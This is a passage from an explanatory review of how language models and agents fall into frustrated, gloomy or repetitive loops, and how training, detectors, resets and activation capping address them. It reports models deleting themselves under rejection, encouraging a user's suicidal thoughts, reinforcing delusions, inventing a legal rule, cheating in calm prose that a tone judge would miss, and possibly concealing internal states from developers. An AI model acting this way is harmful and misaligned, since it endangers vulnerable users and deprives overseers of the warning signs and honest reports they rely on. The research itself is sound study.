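A state can also persist because training gave the model a fixed tendency. The therapy-style interviews in *When AI Takes the Couch* show how hard this is to distinguish from a loop. For up to four weeks, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about their past, relationships and fears. Grok and especially Gemini described their training as a traumatic childhood and kept returning to a fear of making mistakes and being replaced.

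A theme that recurs across a model's answers may come from the conversation rather than from a trait. If the earlier answers stay in the context, a model that has once described its training as a trauma may mention it again because of that description. A therapist's questions also invite this kind of story, because asking about a client's early years assumes that the client had them.

The psychiatric questionnaires that followed provide a partial test. ChatGPT and Grok reported many symptoms when the researchers asked one question at a time, but often reported few when they saw a whole questionnaire at once and recognised it. Gemini's answers did not change with the format. A fixed level of symptoms can't explain ChatGPT's and Grok's answers, while Gemini's look more like a trait. It is unclear whether a loop contributed to the higher scores, because asking one question at a time both disguises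 the questionnaire and lets each answer influence the next.

Asking every question in a new chat would separate these effects. The model would still find the questionnaire hard to recognise, but it would have no earlier answers to build on. If symptoms still appeared, they would be a trait, or at least a standard response to that kind of question. If they appeared only in the long interview, they would depend on the conversation. Rewriting the model's earlier answers would then show how much of the effect came from its own words.

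### When the other speaker is a person

The user in Gemma's tests followed a script, but a real person responds to what the chatbot writes. Dohnány and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting danger in *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and adapt to them over a conversation. A user with an unusual belief may therefore get support for it, express it more confidently in the next message and then get stronger support.

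Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with mental health conditions are at greater risk because they may have more trouble testing their beliefs against reality and fewer people around to disagree with them. In Borsboom's example of a person who believes others can read their mind, isolation removes the people who might correct the belief. An agreeable chatbot can take their place and confirm it.

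Lu and colleagues produced a conversation of this kind with a simulated user in emotional distress. Llama 3.3 70B moved further from its usual character as the conversation went on, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Other conversations in their study ended with a model reinforcing delusional beliefs or supporting a user's withdrawal from other people. These cases show that a model can take part in such a spiral, but conversations with simulated users can't tell us how often real people are drawn into one.

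In these conversations, the model's words and the situation are no longer separate causes, because the model's last reply helps to produce the user's next message, which is part of the situation. Experiments that replay fixed user messages, as Li and colleagues' did, leave out this influence by design, even though a real person might have written something else after a different reply. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies during live conversations, for example by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable version, and track people's beliefs as well as the text.

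## Can training prevent these loops?

Developers can train a model to respond differently when users reject its answers or its programs fail tests. Two training methods have almost eliminated Gemma 3 27B's frustrated replies to repeated rejection. There is less evidence that training helps once a spiral has started, or that it removes whatever causes the frustrated wording.

### Preferring the calm reply

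Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a better reply y<sup>+</sup> and a worse reply y<sup>−</sup>, this method minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y<sup>+</sup>|x)/π<sub>0</sub>(y<sup>+</sup>|x)) − log(π(y<sup>−</sup>|x)/π<sub>0</sub>(y<sup>−</sup>|x))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is the logistic function. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to reach the same loss. Soligo and colleagues set β to 0.1.

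At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the calm reply's probability by e<sup>5</sup> and divides the frustrated reply's by e<sup>15</sup>, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. Factors this large are possible because a reply's probability is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. Making the frustrated reply less likely lowers the loss as much as making the calm one more likely.

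Gemma rarely gave calm replies on its own, so the researchers added a sentence before each puzzle describing the model as "naturally calm and centered" and ended each rejection with encouragement. In three-turn conversations, this reassurance lowered the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, deleted the reassurance, and paired the calm replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles.

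This produced 280 pairs, and most of the contrasts were mild. About 88% of the frustrated replies scored only 3 or 4. The reply about a "wild goose chase", which the judge had scored 0, was one of the calm examples.

One pass of training on these pairs reduced the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all types of test conversation. The pairs contained only number puzzles, nearly all from the second or third turn, but replies also improved in everyday requests, conversations with hostile users and eight-turn conversations. When Claude improvised provocations for up to 20 turns, the trained Gemma expressed about as much negative emotion as Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, though more than OLMo. Its scores on tests of maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall, so it had not just learned to give up on hard problems.

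### Why calm examples were not enough

Soligo and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example replies without marking any others as worse. They used 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary ones. Frustration did not fall, even on the number puzzles. In a second version, they generated the examples with a prompt describing an expert teacher who enjoys explaining impossible puzzles. This made frustration slightly worse, and one reply included "I'm sweating. My brain is mush."

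The researchers suspect that the length of the replies was partly to blame. In the tests where the user's tone varied, the original Gemma's replies averaged 447 words. Fine-tuning raised the average to 836 words, and to 1,074 in the teacher version, while DPO barely changed it, at 433. The fine-tuned replies also contained more prose and fewer numbers, which left more room for emotion. Since the judge scored only the most negative quote in each reply, a longer reply had more chances of a high score.

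The choice of examples may also have mattered. Every example came from a conversation that was calm throughout, so none trained the model to write a calm reply after it had written a frustrated one.

### Answering as if nobody had objected

Consistency training trains a model to answer under pressure as it answers without it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to Gemma's frustration, using a recipe that Shah had described in an earlier post:

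1. They rejected Gemma's answers for 20 turns, on 50 WildChat requests and 15 puzzles, and picked out every reply that scored 5 or more.
2. For each of these replies, they kept the conversation up to that point, including the rejections and Gemma's own earlier replies.
3. They replaced the frustrated reply with the answer that the same model gave to the original question in a new chat. Where that answer didn't suit, Gemini Flash adjusted its tone.

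The result was 1,868 pairs of a context c and a calm answer y*. Training minimised −log π(y*|c), which made the calm answer more probable after the long run of rejections. The training data also included an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve Gemma's other abilities.

The trained model was tested on 25 new requests and 15 new puzzles, with five conversations for each. A control model received the same amount of training, but only on ordinary instructions.

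| | Original Gemma | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat replies scoring 5 or more at turn 20 | 62% | 78% | 0% |
| Puzzle replies scoring 5 or more at turn 20 | 89% | 47% | 0% |
| WildChat conversations with self-deletion | 42% | 18% | 2% |
| Puzzle conversations with self-deletion | 47% | 9% | 0% |
| Average puzzle score over 20 turns | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 |

The control model also deleted itself much less often, so part of that improvement comes from extra training of any kind. But the control showed more frustration on the WildChat requests, so extra training alone can't explain the drop to zero.

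Fine-tuning on calm replies failed for Soligo and colleagues, but consistency training, which is a form of it, worked for Gautam and colleagues. They used nearly three times as many calm examples, placed them after frustrated histories and adjusted the model in much smaller steps. Any of these differences could explain their success.

In one conversation, the user rejected Gemma's answer to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball 13 times. The original model deleted itself, while the trained one calmly explained again why the ball costs five cents. Repeating the answer was reasonable because it was right, but the training would have had the same target if the answer had been wrong and the user's objection justified. The tests measured frustration under uninformative rejections, not whether the model could still use a helpful correction. Soligo and colleagues' calm replies, by contrast,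 usually accept the criticism and check the work again.

The results for DPO and consistency training are hard to compare because the two groups used different judges, questions and conversation lengths. DPO needed less than a sixth as many training pairs, but the researchers had to coax calm answers out of Gemma. Consistency training, which Shah presents as a complement to DPO, takes most of its calm answers from the model's normal behaviour.

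### Matching words or activations

Gautam and colleagues also tried three versions of consistency training that match the model's internal states, instead of its words, between the long conversation and the new chat. One matches activations at every layer, another matches attention patterns, and the third matches the output of another part of each layer. All three made frustration worse, with 85 to 95% of replies scoring 5 or more at turn 20.

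Their explanation is that these methods suit short additions to a prompt, such as a misleading hint. The rest of the prompt is the same with and without the hint, so training can match the activations there. A new chat contains only the original question, so it has no activations to match with those from the rejections and earlier replies. Comparing whole sets of activations also gives no special weight to the few directions that might carry the frustration.

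Training on an unrelated problem worked much better. Consistency training on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, lowered the average frustration score on puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81, although the training data contained no frustrated conversations. Jailbreaks still succeeded about as often as before on the same model.

The result fits Shah's hypothesis that such training teaches the model to keep its usual character under many kinds of pressure. But it comes from one model, and training against one problem can also make another worse. When the researchers used one of the internal methods to train Gemma against sycophancy, its frustration score rose to 5.91.

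### Side effects

Consistency training against frustration changed how Gemma responded to descriptions of notorious people. One test gave the model ten biographical facts about someone such as Hitler or Mao, and a judge scored from 0 to 100 how well its answers kept to humane values. When the facts came before the question, training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5, mainly because the score on the Hitler prompts rose sharply.

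The average fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the facts came after the question, and it fell for all five people tested. The control fell only to 67.8. Shah's earlier post reported no significant change here. Gautam and colleagues suggest that a model trained to respond calmly when a user pushes back also becomes more willing to play a role when asked.

Training also made the model more likely to follow a misleading argument, by 14.4 percentage points. It resisted users' wrong suggestions in 71% of cases, up from 65%, but the control resisted them in 74%.

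The effect on harmful requests is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The appendix reports that refusals rose from 49% to 87%, but the main text gives the same figures as the rate of successful attacks, which would be a large loss in safety. A gain is more likely, since the appendix is more detailed and matches Shah's post. If so, about two fifths of that gain would come from ordinary extra training, because the control's refusal rate also rose, to 65%.

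DPO appears to have fewer side effects, but Soligo and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or adopted characters. DPO could have similar side effects, since they trained Gemma to react differently to the same kind of pressure.

### A model already in a spiral

To test recovery, Soligo and colleagues took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, had Claude reword them, and gave them to several models as prefills. The DPO-trained Gemma's continuation still scored 5 or more in 38% of cases. This was better than the original Gemma but only about as good as the base model. No model recovered consistently.

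The training pairs hardly covered such cases. Only eight of the 280 frustrated replies scored 7 or more, and none came after the third turn. The test is also severe because the model has to change course mid-breakdown, when the most natural continuation is more of the same.

An easier test would let the model finish the breakdown and then start a new reply. Consistency training should have an advantage here, since it trains the model to write a calm answer after its own frustrated ones. Running both trained models from the same late-stage conversations, with and without further rejections, would show whether it does.

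### Is the state gone, or only the wording?

A model might learn to stop writing about frustration while the internal state behind it continues to affect what it does. Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemma by restricting DPO to some of its 62 layers. If training changed only the choice of words, adjusting the layers near the output should have been enough. But training only layers 40 and above had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all the layers.

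The change therefore has to happen well before the model selects its words, which is evidence against very shallow suppression. But the middle layers may also determine whether the model expresses frustration, so the result doesn't prove that an underlying state is gone.

They also measured emotion inside the model. They converted the middle layers' activations into word scores, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer, and averaged the scores for about 1,200 words related to six basic emotions. The original and trained models both read the same frustrated conversation, so the trained model's calmer writing could not affect the comparison.

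In the original Gemma, anger rose to 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first reply, and sadness later replaced it. In the trained model, neither rose above 0.2. In 12 conversations with high frustration, the original model's readings were high before the first emotional word appeared.

This is better evidence than the layer experiment, but it still depends on emotion words, which DPO had trained the model to avoid. A behavioural test wouldn't have that problem. For instance, Gemma 3 12B invented a legal rule after repeated rejection, so researchers could check whether calm-sounding models still invent answers as often.

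*gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, a page by the Hugging Face user ebt005, describes an attempt to measure something other than wording. After Gemma 2 9B answered multiple-choice questions correctly, it was falsely told in a hostile message that it was wrong. DPO trained one copy to prefer less distressed replies, and another to prefer shorter ones.

Distressed language fell by 65.8% in the first copy, short of the 80% the experiment's plan required. Hostility still had as large an effect as before on how strongly the model favoured its answer over the alternatives. This could mean that training changed the words and not the reaction, but ebt005 doesn't treat this result as a clean test because the training missed its target. The model was also never very distressed, with no reply scoring above 4 out of 10. The full results are private.

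Distressed language fell by 34.2% in the copy trained on length, although nothing in its training concerned distress. This supports Soligo and colleagues' suspicion that longer replies contributed to the failure of fine-tuning.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows more clearly that a model's reports can change independently of its internal states. The researchers injected states such as pain and sadness into a Qwen model's activations and asked it about them. Training the model to stop denying feelings led it, under one wording, to report a pattern "with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, even when nothing had been injected. A probe could still tell pain from sadness with 98 to 99% accuracy. But because the researchers injected these states, the result doesn't show that distress arising during a conversation would persist after calm training.

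Soligo and colleagues think Gemma probably can't hide its states strategically, since its worst replies are barely coherent. They worry more about capable models, which might learn to conceal something like anger at a user and still act on it. Developers would then lose a warning sign. They consider the danger greatest when developers train on the model's written reasoning. In their post, they call suppressing emotions after the fact "a problematic strategy" and recommend building stable responses during the original post-training.

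A commenter on the post disagreed with the analogy to people who bottle up their feelings, saying that training people to suppress anxious or depressive thoughts generally helps them, even months later. But the commenter distinguished avoiding a thought from merely not saying it, and didn't know how to separate the two in a language model.

### Training against repetition

Training against repeated text raises fewer questions about hidden states, because the repetition itself is the problem. Unlikelihood training, an early remedy that Pipis and colleagues mention, adds a penalty for repeated tokens to the usual loss:

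L = −log p(w) − α Σ<sub>v</sub> log(1 − p(v))

Here w is the correct next token, v runs over the other tokens already in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 1, one of these other tokens adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. The correct token is exempt, so the model can still learn useful copying. Like DPO, the method directly makes unwanted text less likely.

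Ordinary text contains few loops, so it gives a model few examples of leaving one. Xu and colleagues therefore made artificial loops from repeated sentences and trained the model to give each token a lower probability in every copy than in the copy before. If the target is half the previous probability, for example, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. Consistency training does something similar with moods. It gives the model a bad conversation history and trains it not to continue in the same way.

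Reasoning models may need more than a penalty, because many of their loops start when the model hasn't learned the right next step. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily help. Phi-4-reasoning-plus received more of it than Phi-4-reasoning but looped about as often.

Pipis and colleagues suggest training on examples that show a new choice when the same decision comes up again. In the maps without a hard choice, training on walks that favoured unvisited branches raised accuracy under greedy decoding from 44% to 100%. It is harder to tell when a real model has returned to the same decision, since it can restate the same failed idea in many ways.

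Pipis and colleagues also propose finding the points in a teacher's text that a student model predicts badly, and adding short hints there. In the earlier example, the student gave each of the five hard steps a probability of 0.14 and the easy step 0.30. A hint that ruled out three of the hard steps would raise the other two to 0.35 each, so greedy decoding would no longer choose the easy one. They have not yet tested this.

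### Weaker links or higher thresholds

In the network theory, training could prevent a loop by weakening the links between symptoms or by raising each symptom's threshold, the input it needs to become active. In the worked example, with a coupling of 8 and a threshold of 4, a stress of 1.07 tips the quiet network into the active state. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the required stress to 2.07, and lowering the coupling to 7 instead increases it to 1.22.

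Neither change is enough to make an already active network recover. After the stress ends, the network stays at about 0.90 with the higher threshold and about 0.92 with the weaker coupling. Either change could therefore explain DPO's strong prevention and poor recovery. A larger change of either kind would remove the active state.

The methods against repetition are easier to classify. Training on artificial loops weakens the link between one copy of a sentence and the next. Unlikelihood training penalises every wrong repeat, even the first, so it is closer to raising the threshold for a loop. Hints make the hard step easier, which removes a trigger for loops.

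None of these studies measured whether training weakened links or raised thresholds for Gemma's frustration. An experimenter could test this by giving the original and trained models the same rejections after two versions of the conversation, one with calm earlier replies and one with frustrated ones. A higher threshold should make the trained model's next reply calmer in both versions, while a weaker link should help mainly after the frustrated replies. The rejections would have to be persistent enough to frustrate the original model even after calm replies, because otherwise its frustration score in that version would already be too low for training to reduce.

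## How can a loop be noticed and broken while it runs?

Training makes some loops much rarer, but the software that runs a model may still have to catch one as it happens. Suppose a coding agent is fixing a program that rejects 29 February as a date. It edits the code and runs a test six times, and gets the same error each time. The test is loading an old copy of the program, so no edit to the new copy can fix the error. From outside, this looks much like ordinary work on a hard bug.

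### Counting repeats

The detectors that need the least computation count identical tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a command, search the web or edit a file. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes one for an open coding agent. This detector reports the agent as stuck if the same action gives the same result four times or the same error three times. It also checks for two actions that alternate for six cycles and for three messages in a row without progress.

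OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, offers *Doom Loop Detection*, which counts repeated calls to a tool even if the agent uses other tools in between. Developers choose how many repeats trigger a block, a full stop or one turn with a stronger model. *Tool-loop detection* in OpenClaw, an agent program, warns at ten repeats and blocks at twenty. It is off by default, and its documentation recommends it mainly for smaller models.

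The table shows how these three rules apply to the six failed tests. In the first case the agent only reruns the test, and in the second it makes a different edit each time.

| Rule | Six reruns without edits | A different edit before each run |
|---|---|---|
| Same result four times in a row, or same error three times | Fires on run 3 or 4 | Doesn't fire |
| Third repeat of a call, whatever comes in between | Fires on run 4 | Fires on run 4 |
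| Ten repeats of a call | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The first rule misses this loop because the edits break up the series of identical actions. OpenHands also compares the agent's stated thoughts, so rewording them could get past the detector even without an edit. The second rule catches both cases, but it would also flag a programmer who sensibly reruns the same test after every change. If the fifth edit had been the right one, stopping at run 4 would have prevented the fix.

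Such false alarms happen in practice. In a forum thread for the code editor Cursor, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user reported that the editor kept stopping Gemini with the message "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected". Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that loop detection can fire wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

Even a real repeat doesn't prove that a run will fail. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed 85% of its runs with a loop, but also 68% of those without one. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) also found repetition in successful runs, and therefore uses it as a signal to offer help.

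A second check can reduce false alarms. In *CANDID* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, a simple rule first looks for repeated actions. If the rule finds any, the model examines the screen and recent steps to confirm that it is stuck. This avoids most of the computation needed for an extra model call at every step, but it relies on the judgment of a model that may itself be caught in the loop.

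Exact counting also misses any loop in which the details change. As OpenRouter points out, a new timestamp in each call makes the calls look different, and rephrasing hides repeated text. For reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if a 30-token string appeared in it 20 times. A ten-token sentence has to appear 22 times in a row to meet that criterion, so it is better for counting loops afterwards than for stopping them early.

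### Comparing one step with the next

Measures of similarity can catch repetition that isn't exact. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) called an agent's reasoning stagnant if two successive steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. For two sets of words A and B, this is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of different words they share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. Suppose the agent with the date bug writes "The parser rejects leap days so I will change the date check". At its next attempt it writes the same sentence with "still" and "again" added. The two share 11 of 13 different words, so J is 85% and the detector fires. If it instead writes "Leap years remain broken, and rewriting validation should fix it", only one word in 20 is shared. J falls to 5%, though the plan is the same.

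One of the flagged agents had decided to give up because its tools no longer responded. It called a tool for giving up, then stated the same intention and made the same call again. The detector correctly flagged the agent as stuck, but the broken environment was evidently the cause, and a more original plan might not have helped.

Software can also compare texts by meaning, as Ko and Geiping did with their debates, which would catch the reworded plan. But steady work on one problem also stays on one subject, so the detector also needs some way to measure progress.

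In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) compared several ways of finding repeated patterns in a coding agent's work. A search for recurring sequences of tool names found three loops in 30 unassisted runs. A second method, which compared numerical descriptions of each stretch of work, including the length of the agent's thoughts and whether errors occurred, found 36. The researchers inspected two runs on one task and judged eight of the second method's eleven alarms reasonable. Eleven alarms are far too few for a reliable error rate, but the result suggests that catching more loops brings more false alarms.

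### Scoring the tone

A judge model that scores every reply can detect a chat that grows gloomier without repeating its wording, which counts and similarity measures can miss. Soligo and colleagues used their frustration scale to compare models, but it could also be used for this scoring.

An alarm set at a score of 5 would often come late, because Gemma's average passed 5 only near the end of the eight-turn conversations. A detector could be triggered by a rise in the score instead, but the average rose by less than 0.6 points per turn, and the two judges' scores differed by more than a point on 22% of replies. Comparing the average of the last three replies with that of the first three would therefore work better than relying on a change from one turn to the next.

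This takes an extra model call for each reply, and a second model has to read a conversation that may be private. The judge also misses problems that don't show in the wording. Its score will rise if the agent with the date bug calls itself a disgrace in a code comment, but not if the agent fails six times while staying polite.

### Reading the activations

A probe can pick up signs that the text doesn't show. It adds little computation, since it only applies a fixed set of weights to activations the model has already computed. But it requires access to those activations, which customers of commercial models normally lack, and it has to be fitted to each model.

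In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict when a reasoning model was about to repeat itself. They found that models often repeat the same ideas in different words before they repeat any text exactly. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually common at this stage, as the model keeps reconsidering without making progress.

Once exact repetition has begun, a simple classifier can distinguish it from normal reasoning with over 99% accuracy. To catch it earlier, the researchers gave each sentence i a score x<sub>i</sub> from the same kind of classifier and kept a running total, a method called CUSUM:

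S<sub>i</sub> = max(0, S<sub>i−1</sub> + x<sub>i</sub> − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning, so the total stays near zero in a normal response and grows when the scores stay high. For example, if r is −1, a sentence that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total. Five such sentences in a row raise the total to 7.5, which is above an alarm level of 6. The alarm sounds only once the total has stayed above that level for several sentences. If three are required, it sounds at the seventh sentence.

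Across eight models, the method caught 64 to 76% of these loops before the exact repetition began, by about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens on average. It raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement to stay above the level, it caught 72 to 86% of the loops but raised false alarms on 40 to 62% of normal responses.

Duan and colleagues tested equal numbers of looping and normal responses, but loops are rarer in most real work. If 50 of 1,000 responses loop, and the detector catches 75% of loops but also flags 30% of normal responses, it will flag about 38 loops and 285 normal responses. Only about one alarm in nine will be correct. That might be accurate enough to trigger a second check that uses little compute, but not to stop the model.

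Their method also leaves out loops of digits, because a long division can repeat digits legitimately.

Probes for emotions or for the model's usual character could help detect other kinds of loop. Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the assistant axis as a live measure of drift. An emotion probe might detect desperation that a judge would miss because the prose is calm, but it can also respond to a desperate character in a story the user asked for.

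### Would recovery slow down first?

If a conversation has a tipping point, small disturbances should fade more slowly as the conversation approaches it. Researchers have looked for this slowing in patients' moods. Unlike a high score, it could give warning while the conversation still looks calm.

An experimenter can test a model more directly than a patient, because a conversation can be copied and continued in two ways. After each rejection in a Gemma conversation, the experimenter would make a copy and add two gloomy sentences to the model's last reply in that copy. Both versions would continue with the same user messages. The gap between their frustration scores would show how much of the disturbance remains after each turn. If 40% remains early in the conversation and 90% just before the scores rise sharply, recovery has slowed.

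The experimenter would need many continuations, because tokens are drawn at random and so even identical copies drift apart. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 110 continuations of each version. The experimenter would also need equally long conversations in which the user accepts the answers, because two added sentences are a smaller share of a longer context, and that alone could change the speed of recovery.

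Two existing experiments come close to this test, but neither measures whether recovery slows as a loop approaches. Kaplanski measured how much inserted text it took to move a loop, and Duan and colleagues tracked the level of a score.

Running hundreds of copies of every live conversation is impractical. A detector could instead measure how closely each reply's score resembles the previous reply's, but eight turns provide only seven pairs to compare. The method looks more practical for agents that work through hundreds of steps, but it would still miss a loop that a single bad event sets off immediately.

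### Reminders, blocks and reassurance

The mildest response to a detected loop is to send the model a message. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built coding software that gives the agent a single reminder after a run of identical calls.

Yang and colleagues tested reminders and three more elaborate kinds of help on 90 bugs with three models. When an alarm correctly flagged a long detour, the agents really changed their approach in 62 to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. Short reminders worked best overall, but the agents still fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. In a smaller pilot, DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 21 of 30 bugs alone and 21 or 22 with reminders, while Qwen3-Coder-Plus fixed 19 alone and 17 or 18 with reminders.

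An agent that changes its approach can easily choose another wrong one, and a reminder can also interrupt a good approach. In one pilot task, a package needed for testing was missing. The unassisted agent went on to install it, but the agent that received a reminder tried to write code that avoided the package, and returned to installing it only after further failures. Yang and colleagues therefore decided to wait for three identical calls instead of two before sending a reminder, to give the agent a chance to correct itself.

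Blocking repeated calls is firmer, but Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't remove the model's tendency to repeat them. When their blocker refused these calls and returned the earlier result, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 46.7%, and the success rate hardly changed. The model still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71% of tasks, about as often as before. Asking it to reflect when it got stuck reduced loops even less, to 55.3% of runs. A higher temperature can break up exact repetition, but it doesn't give the model the idea it is missing either.

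Reassurance targets the tone of a model's replies. Soligo and colleagues used calming text to get training examples from Gemma, and it more than halved the model's average frustration score. But about a tenth of replies still scored 5 or more, a higher share than any model outside Google's families reached without reassurance. In the same text, they also told Gemma that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were "both wins", so some of the improvement may come from permission to stop searching. A test could use only the calming words in one group of conversations and only the permission in another.

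In an earlier experiment, from 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 accounts of traumatic events, after which its score on a standard anxiety questionnaire rose from about 31 to 68, on a scale from 20 to 80. Adding mindfulness text to the context brought the score partway back, to about 44. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment measured its questionnaire answers, not how well it worked. Mindfulness text would not help with the date bug, because the test would still load the old program.

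### Starting again, with or without a summary

A fresh context removes the model's gloomy replies, but also its record of what it has tried. The table shows what happens to each part of the agent's work on the date bug if the software clears the conversation or has the model summarise it.

| What the agent had | After a fresh start | After a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Its edits to the code | Kept | Kept |
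| The record that six edits gave the same error | Lost | Kept if the summary lists them |
| Gloomy remarks in the conversation | Lost | May return as "I have failed six times" |
| Gloomy comments in the code | Kept | Kept |
| The belief that the date check is at fault | Lost, but easy to form again | Probably kept |

The second row contains the best clue to the real problem. If six different edits produce exactly the same error, the test may not be running the edited code. An agent with a fresh context would have to fail several more times before it could notice this. The agent's own comments, in the fourth row, can carry the old mood past a reset because the agent will read them again when it opens the file.

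Losing the record of a completed call can itself cause a loop. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs and made two versions of each, with and without the latest completed call and its result. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and in 48.8% when it was missing. This differs from a gloomy chat or a repeated sentence, where the model repeats itself because it can see its earlier output.

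Over whole runs, Qwen3-8B looped 29.0% of the time with its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the software summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. These limits are far tighter than most agents face today, and Qwen3-8B is a small model. But loops also became more common in all three Gemini models tested this way, and were nearly three times as common in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

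Even when the summary included a list of past actions, 52 to 63% of runs still looped. Fan and colleagues instead stored the removed tool results where the models could retrieve them, but the models rarely did so, and their accuracy didn't improve.

For the date bug, a short factual note might work better than either kind of reset in the table. It would list the six edits and record that the error never changed and that nobody has checked which copy of the program the test loads. A stuck model may be unable to write that last point, however.

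OpenClaw has a separate guard, on by default, for resets that fail. After OpenClaw summarises an overfull context, the guard checks the next three tool calls and stops the run if all three have the same input and exactly the same result. Requiring an exact match makes false alarms unlikely, but the guard would miss the agent with the date bug, because that agent makes an edit between tests.

A reset also can't remove pressure that continues after it. When Shah rewrote Gemma's replies to be calm, further rejections brought its frustration back.

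### Limits and exits

A limit on the number of turns can stop a loop without having to detect it. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot gave some users hostile and emotional replies in long conversations, and the company capped sessions at five turns. It began to raise the cap within days. Such a limit stops every kind of loop, including unforeseen ones, but it also stops useful work. That was tolerable for a search assistant, but it would keep an agent that needs hundreds of steps from finishing its task. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has loop detection on by default but no turn limit unless the user sets one.

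Another option is to let the model end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its chat apps, as a last resort against persistent abuse. The user could still start a new chat or edit an earlier message. Ending the conversation would break a loop between the user and the model, but in Anthropic's sample of conversations with Claude Opus 5, failed tasks triggered distress far more often than abusive users did.

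An agent stuck on a task would need a different exit, such as handing the problem to a person with a list of what it has tried. The exit also has to work, which it didn't for the agent that kept announcing it was giving up. Developers have to word the offer of an exit carefully, since Gemma's frequent use of its self-deletion command may be partly due to a note that linked deletion to frustration.

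### Holding activations within a range

Ordinary steering pushes the activations in one direction whether or not anything is wrong. Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, activation capping, which acts only when a model moves too far from its usual assistant character. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect a large sample of activations from the model, both as itself and in many other roles, and measure their positions on the assistant axis.
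2. They set a minimum position τ. The best results came from the 25th percentile, the point below which a quarter of the sample lies.
3. While the model writes, the software measures the position of its activations at every token, in several neighbouring layers.
4. If the position is below τ, the software moves it up to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing.

As a formula, this is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

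where h is the list of activations, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays as it was. Everything in h that is unrelated to the axis also stays the same.

The researchers capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Without capping, prompts that used a role to make the model break its rules succeeded at least 65% of the time. Capping cut harmful replies to these prompts by nearly 60%, so more than a quarter of the prompts still worked. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and the cap from results on these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

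They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages. The capped Llama's replies treated suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress, whereas the original replies had encouraged them. The capped Qwen's replies to a user with delusions no longer included the claim that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

The assistant's typical position is close to the 25th percentile, so the cap probably also adjusts many ordinary replies. The tests suggest this does little harm, but they didn't include long agent tasks or Gemma 3, the model known for its distress spirals. An experiment on Gemma could apply the cap during five turns of rejection and then remove it. If the frustration returned immediately, the cap would only have suppressed it.

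A model that returns to its normal range on the axis hasn't necessarily recovered. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to act as a broker of illegal financial information. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back to its normal range without any capping. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the reruns.

The same problem affects every method that aims at tone or character. When researchers strengthened Claude's desperation, it sometimes cheated in calm, methodical prose, so a judge of tone would not have detected the cheating. A calm agent could keep editing the date program for another hundred attempts, and its operator would have lost the clearest sign of trouble. An operator who calms an agent therefore needs a separate check on the work, such as whether any edit has changed the test's result.
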